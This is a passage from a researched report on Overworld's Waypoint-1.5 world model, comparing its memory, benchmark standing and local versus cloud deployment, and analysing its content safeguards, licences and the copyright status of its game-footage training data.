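Patch memory itself adds no parameters, but it gives the network more tokens to process. Together with the reference pictures and a few complete old frames, it can make the training sequence up to 2.3 times as long. The program also has to estimate distances in the frames it generates.

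*WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) avoids the distance estimates. Its 3D-aware memory takes nine past latent frames, eight of them chosen to jointly cover as much of the coming view as possible, and passes them with their camera positions through an encoder trained to reconstruct scenes from several viewpoints. A second network then extracts what should be visible from each of four camera positions on the path ahead. The result always takes up 3,840 tokens, about a quarter of what the generator processes at once.

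Yu and colleagues timed the two approaches on a group of nine latent frames. Estimating distances and moving the old pictures into the new view took 1.346 seconds, while their own memory took 0.062 seconds. That is about 150 milliseconds per latent frame compared with 7, and Waypoint-1.5 has 67 milliseconds per latent frame for all its work. Even the faster method would take more than 7 milliseconds per latent frame in Waypoint-1.5, because the model generates one latent frame at a time, before the player has chosen a path for the next nine. Encoding the history once a second and extracting a view for every latent frame would take about 0.24 seconds of each second on hardware as fast as theirs. The generator would also have to process the extra tokens.

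When Yu and colleagues replaced their memory with four complete old frames, which take up the same number of tokens, the LPIPS difference between a place's first and second appearance almost doubled, from 0.255 to 0.497. The network therefore needs both stored frames and help relating them to the new viewpoint.

Overworld couldn't add either method directly, because both need the camera's position. Waypoint-1.5 receives only keys and mouse movement, and holding W for a second moves the camera different distances in different games. Overworld would have to estimate camera positions from its recordings, as Qian and colleagues did for their training videos, and also during play.

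Matrix-Game 4.0 relies on conventional software for its memory of places. Its engine records where everything is and draws a rough version of the scene from plain shapes, and the network adds materials, light and detail. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software, can add to the game on request. In an example from Zhang and colleagues that resembles the Overworld founders' favourite, a player opens a door with nothing behind it, the agent creates a storage room with a locked chest, and the engine keeps the chest from then on. The network could still change how the chest looks, so the system also stores a few earlier frames for reference.

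The engine can also enforce rules, such as how many bullets are left in a gun. But a person or the agent must first build every world as a working game, while a Waypoint player needs only a picture.

### No common test

No published benchmark seems to include Waypoint-1.5. Yu and colleagues cite it once, in a list of related systems, but don't test it. They leave it out of their comparison of WorldCrafter with eight other models on revisited places, and out of their results for ORBIA, a benchmark that covers 27 further systems.

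ORBIA can be used to compare several of Waypoint-1.5's rivals. In each of its 720 test cases, the camera leaves a place and returns, either once in about 22 seconds or three times in a longer video. Scores are out of 100.

| System | Overall | Follows the controls | Keeps generated places the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCrafter, fast version | 80.50 | 85.79 | 84.77 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 68.07 | 64.18 | 60.82 |
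| Genie 3 | 66.72 | 55.26 | 54.41 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 65.50 | 45.26 | 69.84 |
| ABot-World | 58.87 | 47.06 | 45.22 |

ABot-World is the closest of these to Waypoint-1.5, because its developers designed it for a single desktop graphics card. It came 26th of 28. That is a poor sign for local models, but it is only one system, and ORBIA doesn't score frame rate or delay. The control scores also favour models that accept an exact camera path. The testers had to translate the path into movement and view commands for Genie 3 and ABot-World, and would have to do the same for Waypoint-1.5.

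How Matrix-Game 3.5 compares with HY-WorldPlay depends on the test. Qian and colleagues report an LPIPS of 0.439 for Matrix-Game 3.5 at revisited places on their simpler routes, better than HY-WorldPlay's 0.616. Yu and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.549 for Matrix-Game 3.5 and 0.515 for HY-WorldPlay. They used different routes and the distilled version of Matrix-Game 3.5, and distillation may have weakened its memory. Each team also ranked its own model at or near the top.

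According to the survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), early benchmarks for exploring open worlds mainly measured visual quality and neglected interaction. *WorldMark* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same 500 tasks, using a small adapter to translate the W, A, S and D keys into each model's own controls. The models that responded fastest were often the least stable. The model with the best-looking images came last in both response time and moving in the right direction. Waypoint-1.5 already accepts the W, A, S and D keys, so an adapter for it should be easy to write.

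### What Overworld has done since April

Overworld's known updates since the release are the Biome test versions of 24 April and the technical paper. In June, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described the company as building game worlds in which a scene such as a spooky forest adapts as a character moves. Waypoint-1.5's row in the comparison is unchanged, while Runway and the Matrix-Game developers have released new models.

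Overworld may release a larger Waypoint. Its download page calls the current model the "smallest dense model" in the Waypoint-1.5 family, which suggests there will be bigger ones. In a dense model, every token uses all the weights in the main layers. In a mixture of experts, which a diagram by Rajpal and colleagues includes as an option, each token uses only some of them. That design would let Overworld add parameters without slowing the model down in proportion, though all of them would still have to fit in the graphics card's memory.

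### Local or cloud

Privacy is the simplest argument for local models. If the model ran in the cloud, Matiana's idea of turning a video of someone's house into a game would require sending that video to a company. CGWORLD (2026), a Japanese trade publication, reported that Waypoint-1 ran without any outside server, and Biome can now run Waypoint-1.5 the same way.

Overworld's argument about delay is weaker than the company suggests, because the network connection often causes only a small part of the delay. Rajpal and colleagues write that other interactive systems generally depend on private servers and can't match the frame rates and delays of video games. Zhang and colleagues list a system called Magpie that takes about 1.55 seconds to respond, but encoding and transmission account for only roughly 0.1 seconds of that. Most of the rest is spent preparing and drawing 20 pictures at once.

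A good server can respond faster than a slow home computer. Waypoint-1.5's 720p model has an estimated average delay of 161 milliseconds on an RTX 3090 and 69 on an RTX 5090. If a server with an RTX 5090 added 40 milliseconds for the connection, the total would be 109. Running locally is clearly faster only for players who own a fast card, although it also avoids the problem of an unstable connection.

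When a world model runs locally, the player pays for the graphics card and electricity, so an extra hour of play costs the developer nothing, whereas a cloud provider pays for every hour. NVIDIA's *FlashDreams*, a software library for running world models on servers, treats play as a continuous session in which the server has to keep the world's state ready and respond to each new input. Qian and colleagues use a whole H100 for one stream of Matrix-Game 3.5. If the chip costs an assumed two dollars an hour, someone who played ten hours a week would cost the provider about $87 a month. Sharing a chip among several players would reduce this cost but could make each of them wait longer. For an occasional player, renting a server for a few hours is still cheaper than buying a new card.

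The main advantage of cloud systems is that they can run larger models. LingBot-World has two networks of 14 billion parameters each and needed 454 GB of memory across eight chips in the test by Qian and colleagues, far more than any gaming card has. Its image quality fell by only 0.04 points out of 100 over one minute on the simpler routes. But larger models aren't always more stable. In the same test, HY-WorldPlay, with 8 billion parameters, lost 23.59 points, while Infinite-World, with 1.3 billion, lost 6.72.

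Runway's large model offers sound and typed actions, which Waypoint-1.5 lacks. In a post that CGWORLD reprinted, Overworld called Project Genie, Google's public version of Genie, "an impressive demonstration of what world models can do."

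## Safeguards, licences and rights in the training footage

A generated world is harder to moderate than a single generated picture because it keeps changing after the first check. A player might start from a harmless picture of a hotel corridor and spend five minutes opening doors. Nobody can check the rooms in advance, because the network generates each one as the player walks in. Rajpal and colleagues argue that reviewing the result afterwards isn't enough, because one prompt can lead to minutes of play.

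False alarms also become a bigger problem. Five minutes at 60 frames per second is 18,000 pictures. If a classifier wrongly flags one safe picture in 10,000, someone making a few dozen separate images will rarely see a false alarm. In the hotel, it would raise an average of almost two every five minutes. The service could check fewer pictures or act only after several flagged pictures in a row, but then it would miss some brief unacceptable scenes.

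Overworld uses several layers of safeguards, starting with the choice of training footage. Rajpal and colleagues describe most of them but give no error rates.

### Screening the footage

Overworld first leaves out whole sources that contain a disproportionate amount of personal information, adult content or material that violates terms of service. Rajpal and colleagues don't name any rejected source or say whose terms they mean.

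Two classifiers then check individual frames. One uses ResNet-50, a standard image recognition network, to find explicit content. The other uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a written description, to compare frames with descriptions of minors in photorealistic, cartoon and other styles. The program records the flagged frames and whether to exclude the clip, and people review the material that scores above a threshold. Overworld can use these records to apply stricter rules later without scanning everything again.

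Overworld chose the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, which normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels and divides them into squares of 32 by 32. A character 100 pixels tall in a 720p recording would shrink to 31 pixels, about the height of one square. The usual preparation also crops the sides of a widescreen image, keeping only 56 per cent of its width. Overworld may have avoided both problems, for example by checking several parts of each frame, but Rajpal and colleagues don't describe such a step.

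The human review can catch false alarms, but it can't find unsafe clips that the classifiers missed. To find those, someone would have to check a random sample of the clips that passed. If none of 3,000 sampled clips were unsafe, Overworld could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of the remaining clips were unsafe.

Neither classifier checks for violence, which is common in video games. Overworld also doesn't list violence among the out-of-scope uses on the download page, so the model will probably generate some.

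### Rewriting the player's request

When a player types a request, a program called the sanitizer rewrites it before it reaches the world model. The program looks for explicit sexual content, minors, celebrities, recognizable brands and other categories that Rajpal and colleagues don't list. It replaces the problematic parts with a safe description of a place instead of refusing the request. A request for Hyrule, the setting of Nintendo's *Zelda* games, might become "green hills with ruined stone towers".

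The system then turns this description into a seed image and a short synthetic video with matching controls. The network receives these as if they were the start of a recorded game.

An early version of the sanitizer also returned a list of what it had removed. Overworld dropped the list because it added delay and another way for the system to fail. Without the list, a moderator has to compare the original request with the rewritten one to see what the sanitizer changed.

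Rewriting affects only the start of a session, so the scene can still become unacceptable once the prepared pictures have dropped out of the model's history. Harmless rewritten text can also produce a picture that resembles a famous character. Rajpal and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurs.

Overworld describes the sanitizer as "an integral component of the generation pipeline" rather than an optional filter. This is true only for typed requests, because a developer using World Engine can start from any picture without any text.

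### Checks during play and before release

Rajpal and colleagues' section "Mid-Generation Classification & Redirection" consists of two sentences about why such a system is necessary. It doesn't describe how Overworld detects an unsafe scene or what Overworld does next.

Hiding the unsafe frames wouldn't be enough, because the model would still have them in its stored history and build the next frames on them. A program would have to clear the history, return to an earlier saved state or insert safe frames until the unsafe ones no longer influenced the scene. World Engine has functions for all three, so Overworld could add redirection without retraining the network.

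On Overworld.stream, classifiers check the generated video before it reaches the player. Rajpal and colleagues don't say what they look for or how often they run. A live service has to check each group of pictures as it arrives, which adds to the input delay. Classifiers built for photographs may also be less reliable on generated images, especially once drift has distorted them.

Overworld is still building dashboards to track what users of its hosted service, Overworld.stream, request, what the system generates and how often it flags something. Before each major release, staff try to get disallowed content out of the model with misleading prompts, long sequences of actions and unusual inputs. The company also tests each model on Overworld.stream to see how people try to get around the safeguards. It says it used what it learned there in Waypoint-1.5, but gives no examples.

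The heading of the testing section mentions an "independent audit", but the text describes only requests for outside feedback and public channels for reporting problems. Overworld could test the whole system by starting several hundred sessions from safe pictures, letting scripted players explore for ten minutes, and having people count the sessions that became unacceptable. Results for each minute would show whether the risk grows with time since the starting picture.

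### What remains after the download

Overworld warns on the model's download page that the hosted service's safeguards "may not transfer fully to raw checkpoint use", meaning use of the downloaded weights. The table shows which safeguards Overworld's published material covers.

| Safeguard | On Overworld.stream | With the downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Screened training footage | Yes | Yes, through the trained weights |
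| Prompt rewriting | Yes | No filter documented |
| Redirection during play | Named, no method given | None documented |
| Output classifiers | Yes | None documented |
| Monitoring | Dashboards in development | None documented |
| Testing before release | Yes, results unpublished | Covers the model, not later changes |

Screening the training footage has the most lasting effect because the network learns less about material that is left out. But anyone can train the model further on other footage. According to Overworld's March 2026 description of the World Engine library, it also loads LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. The description lists the parts that generate frames but no moderation component.

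Biome's test versions from April can create scenes from typed requests on the player's computer. Overworld's release notes mention a parser for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, so a language model evidently helps to interpret the requests. The notes mention no content filter, though Overworld could have put safety rules in the instructions to Qwen. Biome's source code is public, so anyone can check for such rules or remove them.

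Matiana presents this openness as an advantage. He told GamesBeat that people should have "full freedom to hack and develop stuff" on their own devices. His idea of turning a video of someone's home into a game also shows the risk. Someone could use footage of a neighbour or an ex-partner instead, and Overworld would have no way of knowing.

Google's Project Genie runs only on Google's servers, so the company can check every request. Google's *Get started with Project Genie* mentions precautions for minors and for uploaded photos of people. In January 2026, these controls didn't stop a reporter with early access from making playable imitations of *Super Mario 64* and a *Zelda* game, the latter with a working paraglider, Kotaku reported. According to Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026), Google then blocked Mario prompts. Overworld could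 make the same change to its hosted service within hours, but it can't change copies of Waypoint-1.5 that people have already downloaded.

### Licences as a safety mechanism

Rajpal and colleagues describe licensing and product design as "safety mechanisms in their own right". The licences Overworld chose provide little support for this.

The weights of both released models are under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them, as long as they include the licence and keep the existing notices when they pass them on. The download page says that the model is not intended for sexual content involving minors, impersonation, surveillance or large services that remove "reasonable safeguards". The licence doesn't limit what people use the model for, so someone who ignores this list may break the law but doesn't lose the right to use Waypoint-1.5.

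Overworld could have chosen a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets people share a model but prohibits certain uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) examined the licences of about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that developers continue to adopt RAIL on a large scale. Such a licence would give Overworld grounds to sue a company that built a harmful service on its model, but it would be much harder to enforce against one person at home.

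World Engine is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires people who distribute a modified version to provide its source code under the same licence. Rajpal and colleagues write that this keeps changes to the software open, "including any safety-relevant changes", but the requirement applies only to versions that people distribute. Someone who removes a filter for private use doesn't have to publish the change. Neither does a company that runs a modified version on its own servers, because its customers receive video rather than a copy of the program. The related Affero GPL would require the company to offer those customers the source code.

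A developer can also avoid World Engine by running the model through Hugging Face's Diffusers library, and Katarzyński tested it on an AMD card with general-purpose software. The GPL helps outsiders see what a published version changes, but it also gives everyone the right to make those changes.

Rajpal and colleagues also say that the licences discourage "closed, unattributed derivatives". Apache 2.0 requires people to keep attribution notices, but it allows them to sell a closed version of the model. Overworld also plans a larger model for non-commercial research. That restriction would limit who can make money from the model, which has little to do with whether its output is safe.

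The terms of service are a stronger tool, at least on Overworld.stream, where the company can block a user who breaks them. Rajpal and colleagues list Biome as a hosted service under the same terms, but it runs on the player's computer and has an offline mode. Biome is also licensed under version 3 of the GPL, according to its Overworld project page, so anyone who builds it from the source code may run it for any purpose.

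### Who has rights in the recordings

Rajpal and colleagues call Owl-Control "proprietary", which means that Overworld controls access to the dataset, not that it owns the rights to the hundreds of games in it. They don't mention permission from game publishers or describe what the players agreed to. Overworld may have obtained the publishers' permission and the players' consent without discussing them in a technical paper.

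The players' consent matters because a log of every key press can contain private messages. Someone typing 60 words a minute presses about five keys a second. With 15 snapshots a second, most letters would appear in separate snapshots, so a message typed into a game's chat box could still be readable after Overworld simplifies the log. Rajpal and colleagues describe screening the pictures but don't mention screening the typed text. The released model outputs only video, so the risk comes mainly from people who can access the dataset.

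For publishers, the main issue is copyright. A legal analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026) distinguishes a game's functional rules, which copyright doesn't protect, from creative work such as characters, stories, interfaces and music. Game footage contains both. The network can learn from a recording that pressing W moves the view forward, but the same frames show an artist's castle and a designer's health bar.

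US companies that train on such material without permission usually rely on fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. As of early November 2026, they had not settled whether fair use covers AI training (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted a fair use defence for training language models on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that both rulings were limited to the facts of each case. The judge in *Bartz* considered training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books. By the same reasoning, it could matter whether the people who made Owl-Control had bought the games they recorded.

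The first ruling from a US appeals court went the other way. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to develop an AI search tool (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). In an article from the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for rights holders, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling weakens the position of generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

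Ross had competed with Thomson Reuters in legal research. A publisher could similarly argue that Waypoint-1.5 uses games to make rival entertainment. Overworld could reply that a world with no fixed rules, story or lasting map is a poor substitute for any particular game. That defence would be weaker if the model reproduced recognizable parts of the games in its training data. One user of the first Waypoint reported an interface resembling *Cyberpunk 2077*, but nobody seems to have tested Waypoint-1.5 systematically for such copying. Overworld could check by searching Owl-Control for close matches to generated frames.

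Publishers may also have rights under contract. *AI Generated Video Games Are Coming* (Irvin, Taub and Choi, 2023) considers a developer that trains a model on someone's recordings of complete *Grand Theft Auto* playthroughs. It finds copyright law uncertain and suggests that publishers use contract terms as a stopgap. Such terms bind the player who accepts them, but they might be harder to enforce against a company that only received the footage. The terms probably differ a lot across the hundreds of games in Owl-Control.

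No publisher seems to have objected publicly to Waypoint-1.5, and publishers' reactions to other AI systems vary. In October 2025, CODA (2025), a Japanese rights holders' association, asked OpenAI not to train its video generator Sora 2 on members' work without permission. Automaton reported that CODA's members include the game publishers Bandai Namco and Square Enix. A year later, Microsoft and Epic Games sent takedown notices against AI-made copies of their games, according to PlayGround.ru's *Microsoft и Epic Games объединились против ИИ-краж*. The notices did not concern the use of footage for training. In The Game Business' *Take-Two CEO*, Strauss Zelnick, the head of *Grand Theft Auto*'s publisher Take-Two, described Project Genie as an opportunity, even though the company's shares had fallen 12 per cent after Genie's release.

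Overworld's download page prohibits generating copyrighted characters and branded material in ways that infringe rights. This rule applies to what users generate, so it doesn't address rights in the training footage. The Apache licence doesn't settle those rights either, because it covers only rights that Overworld is able to grant and includes no warranty that the model doesn't infringe someone else's. A studio that wanted to sell a game built on Waypoint-1.5 would have to assess that risk itself, without a list of the games in the training data.
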